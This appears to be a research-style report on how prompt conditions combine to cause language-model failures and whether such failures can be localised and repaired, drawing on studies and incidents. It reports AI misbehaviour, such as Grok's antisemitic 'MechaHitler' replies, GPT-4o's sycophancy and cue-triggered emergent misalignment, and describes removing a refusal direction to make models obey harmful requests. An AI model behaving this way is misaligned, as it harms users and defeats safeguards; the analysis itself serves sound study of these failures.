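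The choice of scale matters more near 0% or 100%. For GPT-4o with XML, the senior developer and moderate urgency, adding the effects in percentage points predicts that 94.5% of solutions will be correct, but only 87.8% were. Adding them on the log-odds scale predicts about 92%, which reduces the shortfall from 6.7 points to about four.

The reasoning model o3-mini solved 59.8% of problems without constraints, and each constraint alone raised this by 20 to 30 percentage points. Adding three such gains predicts a success rate of at least 119.8%. The researchers attributed this to a ceiling effect and left the model out of their interaction analysis. The log-odds equation predicts a possible figure of at least 96%, but the model never exceeded 91.5% under any prompt. One constraint seems to have been enough for most of the improvement, much as either setting alone produces the whole effect in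 the program with two faults.

Jadhav and colleagues describe the shortfalls as degradation and warn that combined constraints can make generated code less reliable. But GPT-4o-mini failed 44 problems with all three constraints and 43 with none. The 12.2-point shortfall is measured against the prediction. JSON and the request for thoroughness each helped when used alone, but those gains disappeared when the constraints were combined. It is useful to know that a developer who tested each constraint separately would have been too optimistic, but the combined prompt would still have done about as well as the plain one.

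The result also depends heavily on the plain prompt's score, the baseline. The prediction adds the three single-constraint results and subtracts the baseline twice. If GPT-4o-mini had solved five more problems with the plain prompt, all eight interactions would have shrunk by 6.1 points, and the average would have fallen from −7.6 to −1.5. Because the eight shortfalls share this baseline, they are not independent pieces of evidence. The paper's significance tests don't resolve this, because they compare pairs of prompts and never test the interaction itself.

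The study also doesn't show that the failure needs all three conditions. The researchers call their measure a three-way interaction, but it includes everything the separate effects don't account for. JSON and urgency might interfere with each other just as much if the system message were empty. Checking this would require comparing all three constraints together with each pair, as a software tester does when looking for a minimal failing combination.

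The strongest sign of an interaction in these data is a reversal. For GPT-4o-mini, JSON alone raised the share of correct solutions from 73.8% to 79.3%, but averaged over all nine combinations of persona and urgency, JSON lowered it from 78.1% to 75.4%. JSON must therefore have lowered the share in at least one of the other eight combinations, and no rescaling can remove that reversal. But the gain from JSON alone was nine problems out of 164, and the study does not test whether this is more than chance.

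The results for individual problems would be more informative than the averages. The paper's comparison of JSON alone with the combination of JSON, the senior developer and moderate urgency implies that 18 problems went from correct to incorrect when the other two constraints were added, while eight went from incorrect to correct. The overall percentage reflects only the net loss of ten.

### Studies that use other scales

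Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, found a pattern that may depend on the scale. They gave two open models the problem "3+2=" after various instructions and worked examples, some of them wrong, such as "2+2=3". For each of 8,192 prompts, they recorded the probability that the next token was "5" and divided it by the probability without any instructions or examples. Dividing every result by the same number changes only the units, so they measured interactions on the probability scale.

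They found that wrong examples lowered the probability of the right answer, but two wrong examples together usually lowered it by less than the sum of their separate effects. This was true of 11 of the 14 pairs in the final equation for Mistral-7B and seven of the nine for GPT-OSS-20B. They concluded that each additional piece of misinformation does less harm.

But a probability that has already fallen has less room to fall further. If each wrong example halved the probability of the right answer, the first would lower it by 20 points, from 40% to 20%, and the second by only 10, from 20% to 10%, even though the proportional effect was the same. The published results do not show whether the softening would remain on a log or log-odds scale.

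An, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, measured interactions directly on the log-odds scale. They asked six models about 30,000 multiple-choice questions while the user suggested a wrong answer. The system prompt told the model to put either accuracy or the user's satisfaction first. The user's message could also contain any of four kinds of pressure: demands for obedience, insults, promises of approval, and instructions to accept the user's version of the facts ("reality denial"). Another language model judged whether each answer gave in to the user.

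Their equation has a term for the system prompt, one for each kind of pressure, and one for each pairing of the system prompt with a kind of pressure. Its coefficients show how much each kind of pressure multiplied the odds of giving in under each system prompt:

| Model and kind of pressure | Accuracy first | User's satisfaction first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, reality denial | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5, insults | 9.1 | 1.2 |
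| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reality denial | 3.6 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-Max, reality denial | 5.1 | 0.53 |

Qwen3-32B is close to additive, since reality denial had about the same effect under both system prompts, and the small difference was not statistically significant. The interaction for GPT-5 is large, but insults raised the odds in both cases, so a different scale could remove it. The last two rows are reversals, where reality denial made Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max more likely to give in when the system prompt put accuracy first, and less likely when it put the user's satisfaction first. Both interaction terms are highly significant, although the study doesn't test the two halves of each reversal separately.

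Demands for obedience made GPT-5 and the smaller Qwen models more likely to give in, but made Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max less likely to. Averaging over all six models would hide this difference and make the effect look weaker than it was in most of them.

The equation has no terms for pairs of pressures, so using it means assuming that insults and reality denial never interact. The refund example rests on the same assumption about instructions A and B, but here the researchers could have tested it, since they ran every combination. The published tables also leave out the constant term, which sets the general level of the odds. Without it, readers can't convert the odds ratios into failure rates or work out how many more wrong answers any combination would cause.

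## Sudden failures and the number of conditions behind them

A language model can fail in none of 100 runs with either of two instructions alone and in all 100 with both, even if each instruction only adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of failure. This pattern resembles the fault in the backup program, which never appears under either of two conditions alone and always appears under both, but it doesn't by itself show that the model has a fault with a trigger.

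### A steep curve that imitates a trigger

Let A and B be 1 when a condition is present and 0 when it is absent, and suppose that

log-odds of failure = k(A + B − 1.5)

The log-odds are −1.5k with neither condition, −0.5k with one and +0.5k with both, where k sets how steep the rule is. The conditions do not interact on this scale, because each adds k whether or not the other is present.

| k | Each condition multiplies the odds by | Neither | One | Both |
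|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 | 5% | 27% | 73% |
| 5 | 148 | 0.06% | 7.6% | 92.4% |
| 10 | about 22,000 | 0.00003% | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| 20 | about 485 million | practically 0% | 0.005% | 99.995% |

At k = 2, the pattern looks like a tendency that both conditions strengthen. At k = 20, the rates are practically 0, 0, 0 and 1, the same as the backup program's. With one condition present, the model would fail about once in 22,000 runs, so a tester would need about 66,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. But the first three rates differ slightly, and the interaction disappears completely on the log-odds scale, unlike the backup program's.

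A low temperature can make a single instruction multiply the odds of a failure by hundreds of millions. The software divides the tokens' scores by the temperature before it turns them into probabilities, so a temperature of 0.1 multiplies the log-odds between any two tokens by ten. Suppose the failure is a one-word answer, "yes" where "no" is correct, and the model gives no other answers. If an instruction adds k = 2 to the log-odds of failure at temperature 1, it adds 20 at temperature 0.1, which multiplies the odds by 485 million. With two such instructions and a baseline failure rate of 5%, a tester at temperature 1 would record rates of 27% with either instruction and 73% with both. A tester of the same model at temperature 0.1 would find a minimal failing combination of two conditions. Under greedy decoding, the model would fail every time both instructions were present and never otherwise.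 Longer answers follow this arithmetic less closely because many tokens contribute to the result.

The number of conditions in the apparent trigger can also change with the context. If something else in the context adds k to the log-odds, the rule becomes k(A + B − 0.5), and at k = 20 either condition alone produces the failure nearly every time. A software tester would report one 2-way trigger in the first context and two single-condition triggers in the second, although A and B have the same effects on the log-odds in both.

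A tester can distinguish a steep rule from a real trigger by looking for substitutes. Under an additive rule, a third condition that also adds k can replace A or B, whereas in the backup program notification never makes up for encryption being off. The tester can also vary the strength of a condition and check whether more of one makes up for less of another. If the answer is a single token and the model's probabilities are available, the tester can read the log-odds directly and see a rise from −30 to −10, even though it would hardly ever produce a failure.

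### Examples and activations that add up

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, studied two conditions that vary in strength: the number of examples in the context and the amount of activation steering. A model that reads dozens of questions, each followed by the answer a narcissist would give, tends to answer the next question in the same way. Activation steering adds a fixed set of numbers to the intermediate values the network computes between input and output, called activations. Adding a larger multiple of these numbers pushes the model further toward a behavior, and subtracting them pushes it away.

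Their main model was Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it whether it would say particular statements, with "yes" and "no" as the only answers, and measured the probability of the answer that fitted one of five personas, among them a narcissist, a psychopath and a moral nihilist. The number of examples ranged from 0 to 128. They combined these with 33 steering strengths and averaged over 100 random sets of examples for each setting. Their equation is

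log-odds = b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the log-odds with no examples and no steering, m is the steering strength, a is its effect per unit, N is the number of examples, and γ scales the effect of the examples. The exponent 1 − α is less than 1, so each additional example has a smaller effect. The equation has no term for a joint effect of examples and steering.

The persona's answer becomes the likelier one when the log-odds pass zero, which happens at

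N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

To see what this implies, take the invented values b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so that the examples contribute the square root of their number:

| Contribution of steering (a·m) | Examples needed to pass 50% | Probability at 25 examples |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 64 | 4.7% |
| 0 | 36 | 27% |
| +2 | 16 | 73% |
| +4 | 4 | 95% |

Near the crossover, modest steering makes an unusual behavior usual. No particular number of examples triggers the behavior, because steering and examples can substitute for each other.

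The real measurements followed the equation closely. For steering strengths left out of the fit, predicted and measured probabilities had a correlation of 0.98, averaged over the five personas. Predicted and measured crossover points had a correlation of 0.97, and the correlations in two other small models were 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.91 for Qwen 2.5 7B. A high correlation means that predictions and measurements rise and fall together, though their values may still differ somewhat. Leaving out some steering strengths is also a fairly mild test, since the fit still includes nearby ones.

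Most of this evidence comes from models with seven to nine billion parameters and questions with two possible answers. Bigelow and colleagues also tested a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The correlation was again 0.98, but a few examples were enough to bring out the persona. On a task with three possible labels, the correlation was 0.96. The equation fails when steering is too strong. The probability then drifts to 50%, as if the model were guessing, however many examples the context contains. Steering had no clear effect on another small model, Phi-4-mini.

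The researchers fitted the equation to averages and say that it describes them better than it describes the raw data. If each question flipped abruptly but at a different point, such as after 10 examples for one and 40 for another, the average would still rise smoothly. The study therefore shows that a model's average behavior can change suddenly without a discrete trigger, but it does not rule out sharp thresholds for individual questions.

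### Twelve cues out of twenty

If the effects of conditions accumulate, it is hard to say how many conditions a failure requires. Suppose a failure has a baseline rate of 1%, and a prompt can contain twenty small cues, such as particular phrasings, that each multiply the odds of that failure by 1.5.

| Cues present | Odds of failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0101 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.0152 | 1.5% |
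| 6 | 0.115 | 10.3% |
| 11 | 0.874 | 46.6% |
| 12 | 1.31 | 56.7% |
| 20 | 33.6 | 97.1% |

If a tester counts a configuration as failing when its rate exceeds 50%, any twelve of the twenty cues are enough to cause a failure. There are 125,970 such sets, and each is a minimal failing combination because removing any one cue lowers the rate to 46.6%. No single cue is necessary, since thousands of these sets do not include it.

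As in the refund example, the number of conditions depends on the limit, and so does the number of minimal combinations:

| Limit on the failure rate | Cues needed | Minimal failing combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 15,504 |
| 10% | 6 | 38,760 |
| 50% | 12 | 125,970 |
| 90% | 17 | 1,140 |
| 99% | more than 20 | none |

The number of cues needed is the distance to cover on the log-odds scale divided by the amount each cue adds. Raising the failure rate from 1% to 50% takes 4.6 units. A cue that multiplies the odds by 1.5 adds 0.405 units, so 11.3 cues are needed, which rounds up to twelve. Cues that multiply the odds by 5 add 1.61 units each, so three are enough, and a single cue that multiplies the odds by 100 is enough alone. The count measures how strong the cues are relative to the distance, not whether they interact.

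The most conditions found behind a software failure so far is six, although *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, an archived NIST page, describes the evidence for such low counts as "certainly not conclusive". Programs could in principle behave like the twenty cues. Suppose a program has twenty optional plug-ins that each use 100 MB of memory, on a computer with 1,150 MB free. It crashes reproducibly whenever any twelve are loaded. Counted strictly, this failure involves twelve conditions, but someone reporting the bug would probably write that the program ran out of memory, and a researcher would count one condition. The single-condition failures in the NIST data may therefore include some that depend on a total.

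Covering arrays would easily find the failure involving the twenty cues, but a tester would struggle to identify which cues contribute to it. Each cue is present in about half the tests of a typical array, so a typical test contains about ten cues and fails about 37% of the time. A prompt with fifteen cues fails about 82% of the time, and removing any one cue lowers the rate to about 75%. A tester would need nearly 300 runs of each version for that difference to reach two standard errors. With only a few runs per version, no cue would appear to matter.

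### How closely real models follow an additive rule

The twenty cues are invented, but models do respond to very small changes in a prompt. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, tested models with up to four billion parameters on prompts that differed in wording but not in meaning. The log-probability of the correct answer varied with the wording, and the template around a question usually influenced the model's scores more than the question itself did. A prompt may contain few parts as irrelevant as the backup program's notification setting.

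In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) measured how such small effects combine. Each prompt contained a passage unrelated to the question after it, and they varied one kind of detail in the passage at a time: the animals in a list, the wording of a story, the position of typing errors, or the values in a block of technical metadata. Each passage had 10 to 20 slots for these details, with 6 to 200 options per slot. The question was one of three, each with two permitted answers, such as whether the model prefers 5 or 7. None of the answers is a failure, so the study measures how details shift a model's choices, not how often it misbehaves.

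They drew 12,000 random prompts for each combination of model, passage and question, and read the log-odds of the two answers from the model's token scores. They then fitted an equation with one number for every option in every slot and no terms for pairs. The equation explained a median of about 75% of the variance in the log-odds of prompts it had not been fitted to, across 16 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The share ranged from roughly 30% to 99%, and was lower on average for typing errors and higher for metadata. These figures cover models that answered without reasoning first.

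A share of 75% is hard to interpret without knowing what share a trigger would have produced. If each setting of the backup program is on in half the runs, an additive equation explains two thirds of the variance in its outcomes, even though the failure is a pure two-condition trigger. Compression alone helps predict failure in such data, because half of the runs with compression on fail and none of the others do. But in the story passages each slot had ten wordings. If the log-odds were high when two particular wordings occurred together and low otherwise, an additive equation could explain only about 18% of the variance. A single trigger of that kind could not produce fits as good as most of those that Boix-Adsera and Tessler obtained.

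They also examined how many slots accounted for the effect. For two prompts that led a model to opposite answers, they calculated each slot's contribution g to the predicted difference, and from these computed an effective number of slots, (Σg)²/Σg². This number is 20 if twenty slots contribute equally and 1 if one slot contributes everything.

| Model | Varied detail | Effective number of slots |
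|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | animals | 9.3 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | wording | 17.6 of 20 |
| Qwen3 8B | typing errors | 16.9 of 20 |
| Qwen3 14B | metadata | 4.0 of 12 |

The last row is an exception to the pattern of many small effects. Its result of 4 out of 12 is what we would expect if one slot contributed ten times as much as each of the other eleven. The question was whether the model preferred 5 or 7, and the dominant slot was a field called "priority" that could hold the number 5, so an obvious cue can evidently outweigh many faint ones.

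In an appendix they measured the interactions themselves. They gave each of ten slots two possible animals, ran all 1,024 resulting lists through a model, and divided the variance in the log-odds among single slots, pairs of slots and larger groups. They repeated this with 16 different selections of animals. The same division can be calculated for a pure trigger whose conditions are each present half the time:

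| | Single conditions | Pairs | Larger groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-condition trigger | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Three-condition trigger | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| Six-condition trigger | 10% | 24% | 67% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, measured | 87.3% | 9.5% | 3.2% |

In Llama 3.1 8B, single slots and pairs together accounted for 95.2%. The shares fell roughly exponentially with group size, and in the Qwen model groups of seven to ten slots contributed only about 0.04%. The decline was similar for lists of 12 and 14 animals and for lists of sentences instead of animals. Software failures follow a similar pattern, with larger combinations mattering progressively less. But the software data are counts of failures by the number of conditions that trigger them, whereas these shares describe how much the answer shifts.

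### What the additive equation misses

An equation that explains 75% of the variance still has a typical error half as large as the standard deviation. If the log-odds vary across prompts with a standard deviation of 2, the typical error is 1, so when the predicted rate is 50%, the actual rate could be 27% or 73%. That is accurate enough to establish that most of the effects are additive, but not to predict the rate for a particular prompt.

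Part of the unexplained quarter of the variance may be estimation error, since the equation for the animal lists had to estimate 2,000 numbers from 12,000 prompts or fewer. The rest must come from interactions among the slots, because the log-odds came directly from the models' scores and so contain no sampling noise. In the appendix, where every possible list was measured and nothing had to be estimated, single slots still left about an eighth of the variance unexplained.

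Interactions are larger when the varied parts of the prompt carry the meaning. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) blanked out random sets of words or sentences in a text and recorded how the model's output changed. In their example, the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", neither "never" nor "fails" is a positive word, but together they help make the review positive. A method that scores each word separately gives positive scores to both. On long inputs, equations with interactions reproduced the models' outputs up to 20% more accurately than equations without them.

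They also traced an error GPT-4o mini made on an altered trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people and there is no reason to pull the lever. The model still rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. The most informative effect was an interaction among four words, the two occurrences of "trolley" plus "pulling" and "lever". These words also characterize the original puzzle, which the researchers suggest the model may have learned too closely. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on the fitted equation, and they did not report replacing the four words one at a time to see whether the answer changed.

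*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a later study by many of the same researchers, found that additive fits stopped improving as more outputs were collected, while fits with interactions kept improving. On average, the fits with interactions were about 15% to 25% more accurate. Both studies used tasks that require a model to combine information, such as answering a question from facts in several sentences. Boix-Adsera and Tessler instead varied details that were irrelevant to the question. The results are compatible if the effects of irrelevant details mostly add up, while words that have to be understood together interact. Many instructions in a system prompt are of the second kind, so the figure of 75% may be too optimistic for them.

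The interactions in these studies were small, as they are in software. Kang and colleagues report that most of the important ones involved fewer than five words or sentences. But they designed their method to find groups of up to about five, so it would probably have missed larger ones.

Some failures depend on a single strong condition, such as a backdoor's planted phrase or the goal conflict in the chip-purchase scenario. An additive equation can represent these cases with one very large coefficient, but most of its other terms then contribute little, and "the failure rarely occurs without this condition" is a shorter and more useful description.

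The additive reading is most misleading when two conditions are both necessary and both rare. Butler and colleagues found that when an interaction among several words was important, subsets of those words usually had important effects too. For the strongest effects, more than 80% of the groups formed by leaving out one word were also among the strongest. This makes interactions easier to find, since a search can start with single words and add more.

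When the conditions of a pure trigger are common, each one also raises the average failure rate. A tester who varies all the backup program's settings at random will see an average failure rate of 0% without compression and 50% with it. But if two planted phrases each appear in one prompt in a thousand, the first phrase raises the average rate only from 0% to 0.1%, and a search that begins with single phrases would probably discard both.

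## Whether a failure can be traced to one place and repaired there

A programmer who knows what triggers a software failure can usually find the faulty line and correct it without affecting the rest of the program. When a language model misbehaves, the cause may lie in its instructions, its training, or particular values inside the network. A developer can remove each suspected cause and check whether the failure stops and whether anything else changes.

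### The prompt as source code

Instructions are the easiest of these to inspect and change. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats a prompt as source code that can contain defects, which are errors or shortcomings that make a model's output differ from what the user intended. It sorts these defects into six categories, from ambiguous instructions to poor documentation.

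Some of their examples can be traced and repaired like an ordinary software bug. A prompt may ask for data labeled in one style, such as snake_case, when the program that reads the answer expects another, such as camelCase. The application then breaks whenever the model obeys, and correcting the prompt ends the failure. In another example, a developer tells a model to write tests with a tool called pytest, and later in a long session the model uses a different tool. The instruction is correct, so there is no faulty line to remove. The suggested remedy is to repeat the instruction throughout the session, which should make lapses rarer.

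Tian and colleagues recognize this difference. They separate failures that come from the prompt from those that come from the model or the software running it, and they propose defining a defect as "a failure mode observed in a specified deployment context", which includes the model, the decoding settings and the standard for an acceptable answer. In this report's terms, this defines a failure and leaves its cause open. A prompt can therefore be defective with one model but not with another. Their taxonomy draws on research papers and companies' guidelines, so it is a useful checklist, but it doesn't show how often correcting a prompt fixes a failure.

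### Three lines in Grok's instructions

The best-known attempt to trace a failure to particular instructions concerns Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI explained that an update to the code around the language model had added eleven outdated instructions to Grok's prompt the night before, and that they stayed there for 16 hours, until xAI switched Grok off on X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes much of this explanation, and *groks instructies*, a Dutch web page, reproduces it in full.

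xAI's engineers "conducted multiple ablations and experiments" and named three of the eleven lines as responsible. One told Grok to tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. The third told it to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to reinforce whatever views it found in a thread, including hate speech. The company did not blame the other eight, although one of them called Grok "maximally based" (slang for unapologetic) and another told it not to defer to mainstream media.

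If removing a line from a prompt lowers the failure rate in a set of threads, the line contributed to the failure in those threads. This test gives much better evidence than reading the prompt and guessing, but it doesn't show that the line would cause the failure in a different prompt, or that the other lines were harmless.

Suppose, for illustration, that Grok failed in 9.1% of replies with all eleven lines present, and that each of the three named lines multiplied the odds of failure by 10 and each of the other eight by 1.3.

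| Lines removed | Odds of failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 9.1% |
| One of the three named lines | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| One of the other eight | 0.077 | 7.1% |
| All eight others | 0.012 | 1.2% |
| All three named lines | 0.0001 | 0.01% |

An engineer who sampled 50 replies would expect four or five failures with the full set and would probably see none after removing any one of the three named lines, so each would look like the single cause. Removing one of the other eight would seem to make no difference, because the engineer would need about 1,600 replies from each version to detect the drop from 9.1% to 7.1%. Yet removing all eight would help nearly as much as removing one of the named lines. Ablating one line at a time can therefore miss weak contributors that matter together, as with the twenty cues.

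xAI published no failure rates and did not say whether its engineers removed the three lines separately or together. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether each line mattered or whether the lines interacted. The repair did not depend on the answer, since xAI deleted all eleven lines, restructured the code that had added them, and checked the result on simulations of the threads that had set Grok off.

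This incident had two causes. One was an ordinary fault in the code that added the old instructions, and removing it was an ordinary repair. The other was the way the model responds to such instructions, and none of the repairs xAI listed changed the model. Mediaite's *CNN Correspondent Directs Grok AI to Adopt ‘White Nationalist Tone’ During Experiment* reports that after the incident, a CNN correspondent asked Grok 4, xAI's newest model, to adopt a white nationalist tone, and it produced an antisemitic rant. CNN got similar results over several days before Grok stopped responding that way.

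The name "MechaHitler" also returned, this time through web search. Willison (2025), a blogger on language models, quotes xAI's explanation that Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found the meme about the earlier incident. xAI then instructed Grok not to trust outside sources about its identity, and later added the words "even when asked" to the instruction.

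### A line that hurt and helped

xAI lost nothing it wanted to keep when it deleted Grok's old instructions. The choice is harder when a harmful instruction was added for a good reason. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, gives three causes for the worse results that users of its programming assistant had complained about. One was an instruction that limited the text between the model's actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100 words. Anthropic had added it because its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, tended to be wordy.

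Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. After the complaints, the engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each one, using a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation linked the word limit to a 3% drop in performance for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic withdrew the word limit, losing whatever it had done to shorten the answers. The company says that the limit hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes" but doesn't identify those changes, so it is unclear whether the limit alone would have done the same damage.

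Another of the causes was a conventional bug. To save money, Anthropic's software was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A mistake in the code made it delete the reasoning on every later turn as well. Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive, which a user could easily have taken for a tendency of the model. Although the failure had a definite trigger, a session idle for more than an hour, Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause. The fix restored the intended behavior without removing anything useful.

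### Training changes that looked good one at a time

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because it had become sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to several changes in training. Developers often test such changes separately before combining them in a single model.

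This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent information. One of them rewarded answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change "had looked beneficial individually" but may have contributed to sycophancy when combined with the others. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

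This resembles a triggering interaction, but the separate effects of the changes could also have added up. If the original model gave a sycophantic answer 2% of the time and each of three changes doubled the odds, testers would see a rate of about 4% with any single change and 14% with all three. To distinguish the two explanations, OpenAI would have to train a model with each possible combination of the three changes, which would take eight training runs. It describes no such experiment and gives no sycophancy rates.

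OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, so a small rise from any single change could have gone unnoticed. Some expert testers thought the combined model felt slightly off, but the other evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model.

OpenAI repaired the problem without finding a single cause. Two days after completing the release, it changed the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. The next day, it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. The prompt change shows that developers can weaken a tendency somewhere other than where it arose. Restoring the old model was closer to deleting all of Grok's added instructions, since it removed every change in the update, including any harmless or useful ones. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the incident, OpenAI said it would also revise its training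 methods and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy.

A later, less serious case had a clearer origin. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) recounts that, starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models began habitually mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that model's launch. OpenAI later found that the word was concentrated in an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

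The personality's system prompt encouraged playful language, but the main cause was a reward signal used to train it. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, this signal tended to score answers with creature words above other answers to the same problem. The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without it. OpenAI also trains its models on answers its models generate, so the habit could pass from one stage of training to another.

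Finding the source did not remove the habit from models that had already learned it. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, withdrew the reward signal and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress these mentions in Codex, its programming tool.

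Filtering can also remove innocent text. OpenAI's search for other odd creatures turned up raccoons and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

### Locations and directions inside the network

Researchers have also looked for the cause of a behavior in the network's internal values. In 2022, Meng, Bau and colleagues described a method called causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They gave a model a statement about a subject such as the Space Needle, then scrambled the subject's name inside the network so that the model no longer produced the right answer. They then restored the internal values a few at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Certain middle layers had a strong effect, and the team changed the facts the model gave by editing weights in those layers.

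In 2023, Hase, Bansal and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that tracing results gave essentially no help in choosing the best layer to edit. Edits to layers other than the ones tracing identified could also change a fact. This makes sense if a fact passes through many layers on its way to the output, because an edit at one layer can override what another layer supplies.

*Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) tested tools that look for mistakes in programs that train neural networks, such as a wrong learning rate or a missing layer. Measured against the known corrections, the best of the existing tools found only 31% of the faults on average. The researchers then searched for other corrections that worked at least as well. When they accepted those too, the best score among these tools rose to 61%, while GPT-4 averaged 91%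 on the same task. In many cases, a tool that seemed to be wrong had identified a different place where a repair would work. These were mistakes in training code, not tendencies inside a finished language model, but they show that a successful repair at one place doesn't prove the problem started there.

Other researchers look for directions in a model's activations. Each direction is a set of numbers they can add or subtract, as in the steering experiments with personas. In 2024, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that they had found such a direction for refusal in each of 13 open chat models. They calculated it from the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing the direction made the models comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse, and adding it made them refuse harmless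 ones. Removing it hardly changed scores on most general tests, but it lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

This comes close to a single switch for behavior across many kinds of request, but the title's claim proved too strong. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues reported several independent refusal directions and whole families of related ones. The earlier experiment had shown that removing one direction could stop most refusals, but other directions could still contribute. Likewise, fixing a failure by removing one line from Grok's prompt doesn't show that the line was the only cause.

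Also in 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues looked for directions linked to character traits, including sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts. They reported in *Persona Vectors* that subtracting a trait's direction whenever the model answered could reduce a trait it had picked up in further training, but strong subtraction also lowered its score on a test of general knowledge. Adding the direction during training worked better, apparently because the model then had less reason to develop the trait itself. Developers can therefore use directions to control a tendency, but subtracting one may leave the tendency in the weights.

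### Two meanings of "fixed"

When programmers say they have fixed a fault, they usually mean that the failure can't recur by the same path, as with the microwave's heat table. Anthropic could say the same of the reasoning it deleted, and xAI of the code that added the old instructions. But such a fix blocks only one path, and xAI's did not stop Grok 4 from finding "MechaHitler" on the web.

For a tendency, "fixed" usually means that the failure rate has fallen in the contexts that someone measured. The rate may differ in other contexts, as *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows. The paper tests three ways of preventing *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice.

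One method mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The researchers then asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. In half the tests, they added a system prompt telling the model to format its answer as a Python string, which resembled the code in the training data.

| Model and share of insecure code | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, Python format |
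|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The formatting instruction multiplied GPT-4o's odds of a misaligned answer by at least 70, even though mixing in good data seemed to have solved the problem on plain questions. The researchers sampled each question 100 times from each of three separately trained models, for 2,400 answers per mixture. Sampling ten times as many answers to the plain questions would have made the low rate more precise but would not have revealed the high one, which appeared only when the context changed.

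The cue can be subtle. In a similar experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt said "fishing trip" instead. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA without any mention of fish was the same as before training, so a general test would have shown nothing wrong.

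The other two methods had the same weakness. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation could still be misaligned when a prompt contained cues related to code. In the third method, inoculation prompting, developers add to the training examples a statement that presents the bad behavior as acceptable, so that the model does not learn to behave badly in general. That statement later triggered misalignment, as did similar statements with the opposite meaning.

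Dubiński and colleagues describe their experiments as small and artificial. They think all three methods may still be worth using, because the methods often eliminate misalignment on ordinary questions and make it less frequent even when the cues are present. The models were fixed if the standard is a lower rate of misalignment in the measured contexts, but not by a programmer's standard, because the cues could still trigger the failure and the usual tests did not include them.

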